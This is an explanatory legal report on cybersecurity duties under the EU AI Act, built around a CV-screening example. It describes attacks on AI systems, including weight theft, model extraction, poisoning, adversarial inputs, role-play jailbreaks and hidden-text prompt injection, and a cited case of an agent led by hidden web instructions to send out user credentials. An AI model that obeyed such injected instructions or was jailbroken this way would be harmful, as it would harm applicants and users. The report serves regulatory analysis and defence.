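# Cybersecurity duties in the EU AI Act and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice: model theft, attacks on applications, and how the rules divide them

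## Which EU cybersecurity rules apply to AI, and to whom?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its cybersecurity duties are mainly in two provisions. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist tampering by outsiders, and Article 55(1)(d) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models and the infrastructure that holds them. Most of the Act covers other subjects. For example, it bans some uses of AI, requires labels on deepfakes, and makes model developers document how they trained their models.

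What a company supplies determines which of the two it has to follow, if either. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a legislative timeline last updated in October 2026, describes the basic division between AI systems, which the Act regulates according to the risks they pose, and general-purpose AI models, which it regulates according to their capabilities.

### The model and the system around it

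A CV-screening product shows the difference between a general-purpose AI model and an AI system. A software company, the vendor, pays for access to a large language model that another company trained. The vendor writes standing instructions for the model, builds a page where recruiters upload applications, connects the product to the employer's personnel database and displays the results as a ranked list. The language model is a general-purpose AI model, and the whole product, including the model, is an AI system.

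An AI model is an essential component of an AI system, but it becomes a system only when further parts, such as a user interface, are added. The European Commission's FAQ on the Act bases this distinction on recital 97 (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law). Under the legal definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a general-purpose model must show "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for integration into a variety of other products. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which are programs in which a model takes actions such as calling other software. The Commission considers that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and will itself count as a system, so both sets of rules can apply to it.

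In the example, the company that trained the language model is the provider of the model. The vendor is the provider of the screening system, and the employer who uses it is the deployer. If an employer instead repurposes an ordinary office chatbot to rank applicants, Article 25 of the Act makes that employer the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original supplier must then provide documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

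Article 25 also requires the vendor and the company upstream to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply. This version of the article comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from this requirement, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they give the model away.

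### High-risk systems and systemic-risk models

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first, which applies to the CV screener, is through Annex III of the Act, a list of sensitive uses. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) names recruitment and workforce management among them, along with creditworthiness checks, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A system with a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, which might cover a tool that only converts CVs into a common format. The provider must document that judgement. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, which includes scoring applicants.

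The second route to high-risk status is through Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws. AI that is a safety component of a medical device, toy or lift, or is itself such a product, is high-risk if the product law requires an assessment by an outside body. The Omnibus removed machinery from the part of the list to which Article 15 applies directly, and requires the Commission to write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. For the remaining products, the Commission is to specify by 2 August 2027 where existing sector law already protects people equally well. In those cases, it may limit the AI Act's requirements, including Article 15.

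Neither route applies to most AI systems. When the Commission prepared its original proposal, it estimated that about 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. An online shop's chatbot, for example, must tell customers that they are talking to a machine, but Article 15 does not apply to it.

Which cybersecurity rules apply to a model depends on whether it poses systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Recital 111, as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* page, explains "high impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission considers the criteria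 in Annex XIII, which include the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, according to the text on Mishcon de Reya's site.

Since "most advanced" is hard to measure, the Act adds a number. It presumes high-impact capabilities when the computation that went into training a model exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, a floating-point operation being a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Engineers commonly estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

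training computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters therefore reaches the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a provider above the threshold may challenge the presumption of systemic risk by trying to show, from the model's actual capabilities, that the model presents none.

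Recital 111 compares models with the most advanced ones, which keep improving, but the 10^25 threshold is fixed. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, called the figure a relic of 2023 technology and expected tens of models to pass it within months. He reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one. Two months earlier, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) had listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year, based on an internal note that the news service MLex had seen. The Commission can amend the figure without a new law, through a delegated act that takes effect if neither Parliament nor Council objects within three months (they can extend the period by another three). The review has produced no visible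 change so far. The Omnibus did not amend Article 51, and the September 2026 copy of the article at artificialintelligenceact.eu still has 10^25. Article 55(1)(d) applies to the developer of every model above the threshold, so a higher threshold would release some developers from its security requirements.

The two classifications are independent, so the duties that apply to the CV screener depend partly on which model it uses. If it uses a systemic-risk model, Article 15 applies to the vendor and Article 55 applies to the model's developer. If it uses a small model, only Article 15 applies. For the shop chatbot, only Article 55 applies if it runs on one of the largest models, and neither article applies if it runs on a small one.

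### The attacks

Somebody who wants to harm the CV screener, or to profit from it, can start at several points.

*Weight theft* means copying a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from wherever they are stored or run. For example, an intruder might use an administrator's stolen password to download the files from the developer's servers. The thief can then run the model in private and retrain it until it no longer refuses any request. Preventing the break-in is a matter of conventional cybersecurity, the protection of accounts, servers and networks.

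In *model extraction*, an attacker seeks much the same thing without breaking in. They send queries and reconstruct the model's parameters or behaviour from the answers. For example, a rival vendor could submit a hundred thousand invented CVs, record the scores and train its own screener to give the same ones. The copy is usually approximate, but each query may look like an ordinary customer's.

Poisoning happens before the product is in use. In *data poisoning*, the attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from. For example, an attacker might slip in old application files in which every graduate of a certain college got the job, so that the screener learns to favour that college. *Model poisoning* corrupts a ready-made component. The vendor might download a free pre-trained model that an attacker has altered to give the top score to any job application containing a secret word.

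*Adversarial examples* change the input, not the model, often too slightly for a person to notice. For example, an applicant could add a faint pattern of dots to a scanned certificate so that the software reads a fail as a distinction.

The remaining attacks use language. In a *jailbreak*, a user gets a model to do what its safety training or filters should prevent. For example, a recruiter might get a recipe for poison gas from the screener's chat window by asking it to play a chemist in a novel. In *prompt injection*, somebody inserts instructions that divert the system from its intended use. The injection is *direct* if the attacker types the instructions in, as when an applicant tells the screener's chat window to ignore its orders and reveal the scoring criteria. It is *indirect* if the instructions are in material that the system reads later. For example, an applicant might add a line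 to a CV, in white text on a white background, telling the model to rank this candidate first, and the recruiter might upload the file without seeing the line.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably and a single text can be both. A model that never gives out a weapons recipe could still obey hidden white text in a job application telling it to rank a weak candidate first, because that ranking breaks no safety rule. The underlying weakness is that a language model receives the vendor's instructions and the applicant's text as one stream of words and can't reliably tell instructions from content. The vendor can reduce this risk, for instance by stripping hidden text from uploads or keeping the model away from the personnel database. Securing the model developer's servers is outside its control, but if it runs a downloaded model on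 its own machines, it has weights to protect there too. It therefore matters in practice whether a legal duty falls on the system or on the model.

### How a short duty becomes a list of measures

Articles 15 and 55 leave the list of specific controls to separate documents, as EU law normally does. The AI Act uses a different kind of document for each article.

Vendors of high-risk systems can show that they comply by following a harmonised standard. The Commission asks the European standardisation organisations, private bodies in which industry experts and others draft technical rules, to write one. Once the Commission has cited the finished standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, anyone who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirement. If the vendor of the CV screener has followed such a standard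 for Article 15, an authority that doubts the product's security has to show why it falls short. A vendor may use its own methods instead, but then has to demonstrate that they satisfy the article. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so for any attack the standard omits, the vendor still has to meet the requirements of the article itself. prEN 18282, written for the cybersecurity part of Article 15, is currently a draft, so following it gives no presumption of conformity.

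General-purpose models are covered by a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may show compliance through the Code or by other appropriate means. The Code has three chapters, and the one on safety and security is meant only for providers of systemic-risk models.

Following the Code gives a signatory less than following a harmonised standard gives a manufacturer. According to recital 41 of the EU's Omnibus, codes of practice under the Act "have limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. The legislators gave this as a reason to remove the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act. The Commission still publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, after taking into account the view of a board of member-state representatives, and providers may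 rely on a code that is. A model developer that follows the Code therefore has a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, but it must still show this. A harmonised standard for models, if one appears, would also carry the full presumption under Article 55.

### The calendar in December 2026

Under the original timetable, Article 15 would have applied to the CV screener from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. But the standards were late, and so were the national authorities that were to supervise the rules. The Commission proposed to start the high-risk duties once standards and other support were ready, with a delay of at most 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I. Parliament and Council preferred certainty and instead set fixed dates at those outer limits. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original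 deadline. Legal 500 warns companies not to plan on a further extension, since the new dates do not depend on when standards are published.

| Date | What applies | Basis in the amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models, including Article 55 | Article 113, point (b) |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of those duties, including fines | Article 113, general date |
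| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | Article 111(3) |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties, including Article 15, for Annex III uses such as recruitment | Article 113, point (c)(i) |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in products under Annex I | Article 113, point (c)(ii) |

The second row is based on the amended *Article 113*, which applies the chapter on general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, except for Article 101 on fines. Article 101 applies from the general date, 2 August 2026, as do the Commission's powers of investigation, which are in another chapter. The Omnibus did not amend the paragraph that sets the third row's deadline of August 2027 for older models, and Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*, a calendar drawn up after the amendments, gives the same date.

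The model duty is enforceable now, but Article 15 does not yet bind anyone. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reported that enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says the first formal requests for information, some of them about model security, were made on 29 August. A company that released a systemic-risk model in 2026 must already protect the model's weights under the AI Act. The vendor of a CV screener built on that model has no cybersecurity duty under the Act until December 2027, though other EU laws may impose one.

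High-risk systems that are on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Recital 39 of the EU's Omnibus applies this to the type and model of a system, so a single unit lawfully sold in time covers all later ones of the same design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. But a private-sector CV screener that goes on sale in November 2027 never has to meet Article 15 if its design stays the same. The exemption therefore depends on what counts as a significant change. Vendors of such products tend to replace the underlying language model whenever a better one comes out, and the Omnibus doesn't say whether that alone is enough, though it is hard to think of a more significant change to a product of this kind.

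## What does Article 15 require of high-risk AI systems?

Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as the vendor of the CV screener, to make the system accurate, robust and secure against attack. A vendor has commercial reasons to do so anyway, since few employers would pay for a screener that doesn't work. The Commission acknowledged this in its impact assessment for the original proposal but wanted a legal requirement so that substandard suppliers would have to improve (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*).

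The text, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces, has five paragraphs.

| Paragraph | Subject | Who must act | Level required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Provider | "appropriate", and consistent throughout the lifecycle |
| 2 | Benchmarks and methods of measurement | Commission | It must "encourage" them |
| 3 | Statement of accuracy in the instructions for use | Provider | No minimum figure |
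| 4 | Errors, faults and feedback loops | Provider | "as resilient as possible" |
| 5 | Attacks | Provider | "resilient", with solutions appropriate to the risks |

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act that marks every amendment in colour, shows no change to Article 15, but amendments to other articles affect it. Besides the possible exemptions for AI in regulated products, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a rule to Article 42 under which some systems that satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

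### Accuracy, consistency and errors

Under Article 8, the level that is "appropriate" for paragraph 1 depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Recital 74 names the same two criteria, and *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists it alongside Article 15 in its questions about legal conformity. A screener that rejects applicants before anyone reads their CVs presumably needs to be more accurate than one that only suggests a reading order.

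The Act does not define accuracy, and Nolte and colleagues conclude that the provider may choose the metric. That choice also affects how robust a product appears. Engineers often measure robustness as a difference between two test results:

robustness gap = accuracy on ordinary test data − accuracy on altered test data

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 50 of them are suitable. The screener finds 40 of the 50 and wrongly passes 30 others, so it is right about 960 applicants, or 96%. Then a new CV layout that the screener can't read becomes popular, and it rejects everybody. It is still right about 950 applicants, or 95%. Overall accuracy has fallen by only one percentage point, although the share of suitable candidates found has fallen from 80% to zero. Nolte and colleagues want standards and Commission guidelines to specify how providers should choose a metric, because a provider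 could otherwise pick whichever one makes its product look best.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage common benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. It doesn't name cybersecurity, which could be covered only as one of "any other relevant performance metrics". Paragraph 3 requires the vendor to declare the accuracy level and the metric in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the vendor has tested, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. If the vendor knows that hidden text in an uploaded CV can mislead the screener, the employer should be able to read about it in the instructions.

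The system must also perform "consistently" throughout its "lifecycle", but the Act defines neither word. Nolte and colleagues suggest measuring consistency by how much a score such as accuracy varies over time, but nobody has yet set how much variation is acceptable. "Lifecycle" could mean the period of use, which Article 12 calls the "lifetime", or could also include design and development. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) objects that a company could satisfy this requirement by demonstrating steady behaviour, without reliability mechanisms such as fixing the model version, monitoring incoming data and being able to restore an earlier version. That is true of the word "consistently" alone, but Article 9 requires risk management over the whole lifecycle, and Article 17 requires written procedures for managing modifications and for monitoring the product after sale. A company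 that swapped models without any checks would therefore struggle to show compliance with the Act as a whole.

Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people or other software interact with the system. The vendor must take technical and organisational measures against them, which may include backups and fail-safe plans. If the system keeps learning after sale, the vendor must also eliminate or reduce feedback loops as far as possible. A loop could form if the screener retrains itself on the employer's recent hires, most of whom it had ranked highly. It would then learn from its own earlier preferences and might strengthen them. A screener that never retrains can have a similar problem, for instance if applicants start writing their CVs to suit it. Paragraph 4 does not mention this case, but Nolte and colleagues think that the general accuracy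 requirement in paragraph 1 may still apply.

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) attributes the generality of these provisions to the Act's ambition to cover all kinds of AI in one law, and argues that they need detailed standards suited to each context. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) raise a different problem, which better standards might not fix. They find that paragraph 4 treats robustness mainly as a matter of technical faults, to be handled with a spare component or a shutdown mechanism. But an AI agent can fail with every component working, for example by pursuing its goal in a way nobody intended. They still consider robustness the most suitable of Article 15's requirements for agents, because robustness concerns how stable a system's behaviour is as conditions change.

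### Accidents and attacks

Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for two properties. A model has non-adversarial robustness if it copes with noise or with data unlike its training data, and adversarial robustness if it withstands inputs designed to mislead it. Nolte and colleagues match the first to what the Act calls robustness in paragraph 4, and the second to what it calls cybersecurity in paragraph 5. On this reading, a smudged certificate that confuses the CV screener is a robustness problem, while a pattern of dots that the applicant added to mislead it is a cybersecurity problem. They offer this as a simplified model, since cybersecurity also includes problems outside machine learning, such as break-ins to servers.

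Some of the confusion comes from the Act's drafting history. The Act builds on an expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines, which treated resistance to attack as part of robustness, as did the Commission's 2020 White Paper. The Commission's first draft of the Act moved it to cybersecurity. Recital 27 still includes resilience against attempts to alter a system's use under technical robustness, which Nolte and colleagues consider a remnant of the older scheme.

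The Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, but only "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the standard for attacks is slightly lower, and justify this on the ground that a provider has less control over attackers than over its own errors. Earlier drafts support their reading. The text quoted in *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) said only "resilient" for errors, and the draft in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) used the same word for attacks, so legislators at some point raised the standard for errors alone. The difference may matter little in practice. Article 9 allows some remaining risk in both cases and lets the provider balance one requirement against another. A vendor that discovers its product has misread a batch of CVs also may not know whether an error or an attack was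 the cause.

The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which set up a system of security certificates, gives cybersecurity a wider meaning than the cybersecurity paragraph of Article 15 does. It defines the term as the protection of networks, information systems and people from cyber threats, both accidental and deliberate. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, authorities presume that a system with such a certificate meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. Nolte and colleagues warn that the difference in meaning could make the rules ambiguous, though they don't give a case in which it would change the outcome.

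### What paragraph 5 says about attacks

Paragraph 5 begins with a general duty that high-risk systems withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting a weakness. The draft quoted in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* had only "use or performance". Adding "outputs" matters for the CV screener because an applicant who cheats their way to the top of one list has changed an output, even if the product's average performance is unchanged.

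The next sentence requires technical solutions that are "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Nolte and colleagues read this as acknowledging that complex models can't withstand every attack. Developers can't foresee every method attackers will use, and attackers adapt to each new defence. On this reading, a successful attack does not by itself prove that the vendor broke the law. Compliance would depend on whether the vendor's defences were reasonable for the product's purpose and the state of the art, and whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

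The last sentence lists "AI specific vulnerabilities": data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples (also called model evasion), confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Nolte and colleagues define confidentiality attacks as attempts to extract information about the training data or the model itself. In a membership inference attack, for example, someone uses the screener's answers to work out whether a particular person's application was in its training data. Siegmann and Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) summarised the Commission's proposal as covering data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws, with no mention of confidentiality.

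Nolte and colleagues propose testing whether a vulnerability is specific to AI by imagining that an ordinary program with fixed rules replaces the AI model. If the vulnerability would disappear, it is specific to AI. A hidden instruction to rank a candidate first would have no effect on a screener that simply added up years of experience, so that vulnerability is specific to AI. A stolen administrator's password would still work, so it is not specific to AI, but it is still a vulnerability of the system and falls under the general duty at the start of the paragraph.

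The vendor must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" the listed attacks. The Act doesn't explain how these verbs differ. To counter data poisoning, a vendor might restrict who can add old application files and check the trained screener for odd patterns in its rankings. If the screener always ranks one college's graduates first, the vendor might take it offline, retrain it on clean files and have a recruiter review its rankings in the meantime.

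Article 15 requires these measures only "where appropriate". This most naturally means that a vendor may leave out a measure when the attack cannot happen to its product or would do little harm. For example, a vendor that never trains a model has few reasons to guard training data. The vendor still may not ignore an attack altogether, because the phrase qualifies only the list of measures, not the general duty. The list is also incomplete. It is introduced with the words "shall include", so Nolte and colleagues treat it as a set of examples.

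The Act describes model poisoning as manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training". Read literally, this covers a vendor that downloads a corrupted model and trains it further, but not one that uses the corrupted model as it is. Nolte and colleagues define the attack more broadly, as manipulation of a trained model. The general duty would apply to both vendors under either definition.

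"Model flaws" is harder to interpret. In ordinary software, a flaw is usually a programmer's mistake, but the other items on the list are attacks that work even on a model with no mistakes in it. Nolte and colleagues suggest reading the term as a catch-all for any flaw that lets somebody exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), which counts eight requirements in Article 15, also lists "exploitation of model flaws" as a source of risk separate from poisoning and adversarial input. Under either interpretation, it is unclear what a vendor should do about model flaws.

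Nolte and colleagues also point out that paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions against attacks, although paragraph 4 requires organisational measures against errors. Other EU laws on security, including the General Data Protection Regulation, require both technical and organisational measures. Organisational measures include deciding which employees have administrator passwords and who takes charge after a break-in, and a system without them is hardly secure. Nolte and colleagues leave open whether the concept of cybersecurity already implies such measures, but note that either way the employer, as deployer, must take organisational measures to ensure staff follow the instructions for use.

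*Recital 76* describes cybersecurity more broadly than paragraph 5. It says that attackers may exploit training data, trained models, a system's other digital assets or "the underlying ICT infrastructure", meaning the servers and networks on which the system runs. It also says that providers should take suitable measures, "such as security controls", that take this infrastructure into account. The recital mentions attempts to "compromise" a system's "security properties", and such a compromise need not change how the system behaves. Recitals help courts interpret an article but do not create duties, so how far paragraph 5 extends in the following three cases is a matter of interpretation.

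### A jailbreak by a paying user

Suppose the CV screener refuses to sort candidates by age, but a recruiter whose employer pays for the product finds a prompt that makes it do so. The recruiter has altered an output by exploiting a weakness, but it is doubtful whether the recruiter is an "unauthorised third party", a term the Act doesn't define.

On a narrow interpretation, the recruiter is not an unauthorised third party. The recruiter has a valid login and works for the deployer, which is a party to the arrangement with its own duties under the Act. Recital 76 refers to "malicious third parties", which also suggests outsiders. Article 15 does not mention users who get round safeguards, though the legislators mentioned them elsewhere when they had them in mind. Recital 115, on systemic-risk models, lists the circumvention of safety measures. In 2026, when Parliament and Council banned AI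 systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, they required safeguards that take foreseeable misuse into account, and recital 12 of the Omnibus expressly mentions circumvention.

A wider interpretation depends on what the person was authorised to do. The employer's licence allows the recruiter to rank candidates, but it does not allow anybody to switch off the product's protections. On this view, the recruiter is unauthorised to do so, and anyone other than the vendor could be a third party. Recital 77 gives this view slight support. It describes the same kind of attack as recital 76 but uses "unauthorised" instead of "malicious", so it does not seem to require bad intentions. Nolte and colleagues treat jailbreaks as a cybersecurity matter because jailbreaks exploit a vulnerability to get past safety constraints, but they do not discuss who the jailbreaker is.

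Gardhouse and colleagues classify the recruiter's behaviour under robustness instead. For them, a robust system keeps working as intended even when "users or third parties" deliberately try to bypass its safeguards. This classification avoids the problem of who counts as a third party, and it fits the older meaning of robustness that survives in recital 27. It fits the wording of paragraph 4 less well. That paragraph mentions interaction with people, but "errors, faults or inconsistencies" would be a strange description of a deliberate trick.

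The narrow interpretation seems closer to the text. Under it, the vendor would have no specific duty to make the system resilient against a recruiter who jailbreaks it, but the vendor still could not ignore jailbreaks. Article 9 requires providers to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and to reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, and a vendor can easily foresee that some recruiters will try to sort by age. The employer must also make sure that recruiters use the product according to its instructions. An applicant who jailbreaks the screener through its chat window, or an outsider who does so with a stolen login, is a third party on any interpretation.

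### Hidden instructions in a CV

Article 15 and recital 76 do not name prompt injection, but the general duty covers the standard example, in which a job applicant hides an instruction in white text in a CV. The applicant is a third party, neither the vendor nor the employer, and is authorised to submit a CV but not to decide the ranking. The applicant changes the output by exploiting the model's inability to tell instructions from content.

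It is less certain that prompt injection belongs on the list of AI-specific attacks, but it seems reasonable to include it under adversarial examples, the closest item. The Act describes these as inputs designed to make the model "make a mistake". The vendor wanted a ranking on merit and got something else, which is arguably a mistake. White text on a white background also closely matches Nolte and colleagues' description of an input that an adversary has modified, often in a way people can't see, to change the result. One could object that a language model makes no mistake when it obeys a hidden instruction, since developers train it to follow instructions. Even if a court excluded prompt injection for that reason, the vendor would still need technical solutions appropriate to the risk.

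Those solutions will often be outside the model. Machine-learning research concentrates on making models more resistant, but Article 15 applies to systems. Nolte and colleagues interpret it as requiring the provider to assess each component before judging the whole system. For the CV screener, this means examining the upload page and the connection to the personnel database as well as the language model. Removing hidden text from uploads counts towards compliance, even though the model itself remains as vulnerable to such text as before.

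Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the list in paragraph 5 is suited to agents. They describe a case in which attackers hid instructions on a website, and Google's coding agent Antigravity read them, collected a user's credentials and code, and sent them out. A CV screener that can send emails might be vulnerable in the same way. A hidden instruction could make it look up salaries in the personnel database and include them in its reply to the applicant. The agent is supposed to look up records and write to applicants, and the harm comes from combining the two. The list concerns tampering with data, models or inputs at particular points and gives little guidance on sequences of permitted actions. Gardhouse and colleagues accept, however, that Article 15 is broad enough to address many kinds of manipulation. Since the attacker in this example has altered the system's use, the vendor has a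 duty to guard against the attack, but must look elsewhere for guidance on how to do so.

### Stolen weights

If an intruder copies the screener's weights from the vendor's server, the product's use, outputs and performance stay the same, so the theft does not fit the general duty in paragraph 5. Gardhouse and colleagues accordingly describe Article 15 as being about how systems behave when somebody interferes with them, and discuss the theft or copying of models under Article 55 instead. Nolte and colleagues disagree and include the theft of model weights among the threats that paragraph 5 is meant to counter, along with unauthorised access and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a service until it stops working.

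The best argument that Article 15 covers model theft is its reference to confidentiality attacks. If these are attempts to extract information about a model, copying its weights is the most complete example. Recital 76 also mentions a system's "security properties", which security engineers usually take to include confidentiality, and the infrastructure where the weights are stored. Article 15(1) also requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity without limiting this duty to attacks that change the system's behaviour.

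However, the reference to confidentiality attacks is in the sentence about AI-specific vulnerabilities, and theft using a stolen password fails Nolte and colleagues' own test, because an intruder could download a program of fixed rules in the same way. Article 15 covers model extraction fairly clearly. A rival who submits a hundred thousand invented CVs and learns from the scores is exploiting information in the model's answers, which is how researchers understand a confidentiality attack. Article 15 probably covers theft as well, but the case for this depends more on paragraph 1 and a non-binding recital than on the wording of paragraph 5.

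Even if Article 15 applies to theft, it may not require very strong protection for the weights. The measures have to be appropriate to the risks, and Nolte and colleagues note that the Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The vendor's loss of a trade secret is not one of those risks. The theft of a CV screener would matter under Article 15 mainly because of what the thief could do next, such as recovering personal data about past applicants, or testing CVs in private until one with hidden text reliably ranks first.

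## What does the draft European cybersecurity standard cover, and what does it leave out?

prEN 18282 is a draft technical standard on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. The letters "prEN" mark a European standard that is still provisional. Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires vendors to make such systems resilient against attacks but does not specify how, and the draft is intended to supply a method. It covers weaknesses that are peculiar to AI, such as poisoned training data, and leaves out the protection of servers, accounts and networks.

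### From the Commission's request to the draft

The Commission asked for the standard in May 2023, while Parliament and Council were still negotiating the Act, and wanted it by the end of April 2025. It sent the request, M/593, to CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, and later amended it through a further request, M/613. The cover page of CEN-CENELEC's draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists members from 34 countries, including the UK, Switzerland and Türkiye. If CEN and CENELEC adopt the draft, every member must make it a national standard without changing it.

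The work went to JTC 21, a joint committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. The Council of the European Union's slides, *Harmonised standards in support of AI Act*, list the five foundational standards that the committee is writing for the Commission, on trustworthiness, risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. Working group 5 of JTC 21 drafted the cybersecurity standard.

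Work on the draft standard started on 2 October 2024, more than a year after the Commission's request, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a page on the project by DIN, the German standards body. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue shows that the draft was due to go out for public comment by 27 August 2025, but it went out on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late.

Other drafts were late too, and in October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two main changes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the usual formal vote. CEN-CENELEC did not name the six drafts. It aimed to have the key standards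 available by the last quarter of 2026.

CEN-CENELEC described the package as a balance between speed and the principles of inclusiveness, transparency and consensus. JTC 21 has had the widest participation of any European AI standards work. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) counted around 200 people at the committee's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission pressed for the "long-overdue standards" at that meeting. Agreement among so many people takes time, which probably explains part of the delay. The subject is also new, and the drafters warn that some AI security techniques are not yet mature.

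The Commission's Executive Vice-President, Henna Virkkunen, also cited unfinished standards as one of her reasons for postponing the high-risk duties, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

How private committees write these rules has also drawn complaints. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, has described a case in which the complainant met the Commission in January 2025 and discussed which transparency rules apply to CEN and CENELEC and how varied the experts in JTC 21 are. In the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more transparent.

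Access to the draft is also limited. DIN sells the English version from €149.80. The free sample contains the introduction, the scope and many of the definitions, but only the headings of the clauses on the method and the measures. These headings and definitions still show fairly clearly how the draft works and where its limits are.

### The enquiry and what comes after it

In a public enquiry, national standards bodies collect comments on a draft and vote on it. The Lithuanian enquiry on prEN 18282 opened on 15 May 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's entry in the Lithuanian catalogue, and closed on 14 July. The German enquiry closed a day later. Danish Standards' *Public Enquiry Seminar* advertised a free webinar on 28 May where a working group member would present the draft and the organisers would explain how to comment.

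No result appears in the public listings. In November 2026, DIN's project page and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in a database of standards work, still listed prEN 18282 as a draft and showed no later vote. The catalogue entry from June gives 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date.

If the draft does well in the enquiry and skips the formal vote, the text of May 2026 could become the first edition with few changes, and any gaps that commenters pointed out could remain. Under the October 2025 package, JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next version, which it starts preparing right after publication. If the members rejected the draft, the working group would presumably have to revise it before publication.

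A published standard gives vendors a presumption of conformity only after the Official Journal cites it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first checks whether the standard accurately reflects the Act, then has it cited. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin of 2 December from the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, reports that the first AI Act standard to be cited was EN 18286, on quality management. The Official Journal therefore did not cite prEN 18282 before EN 18286, and the draft currently gives no presumption.

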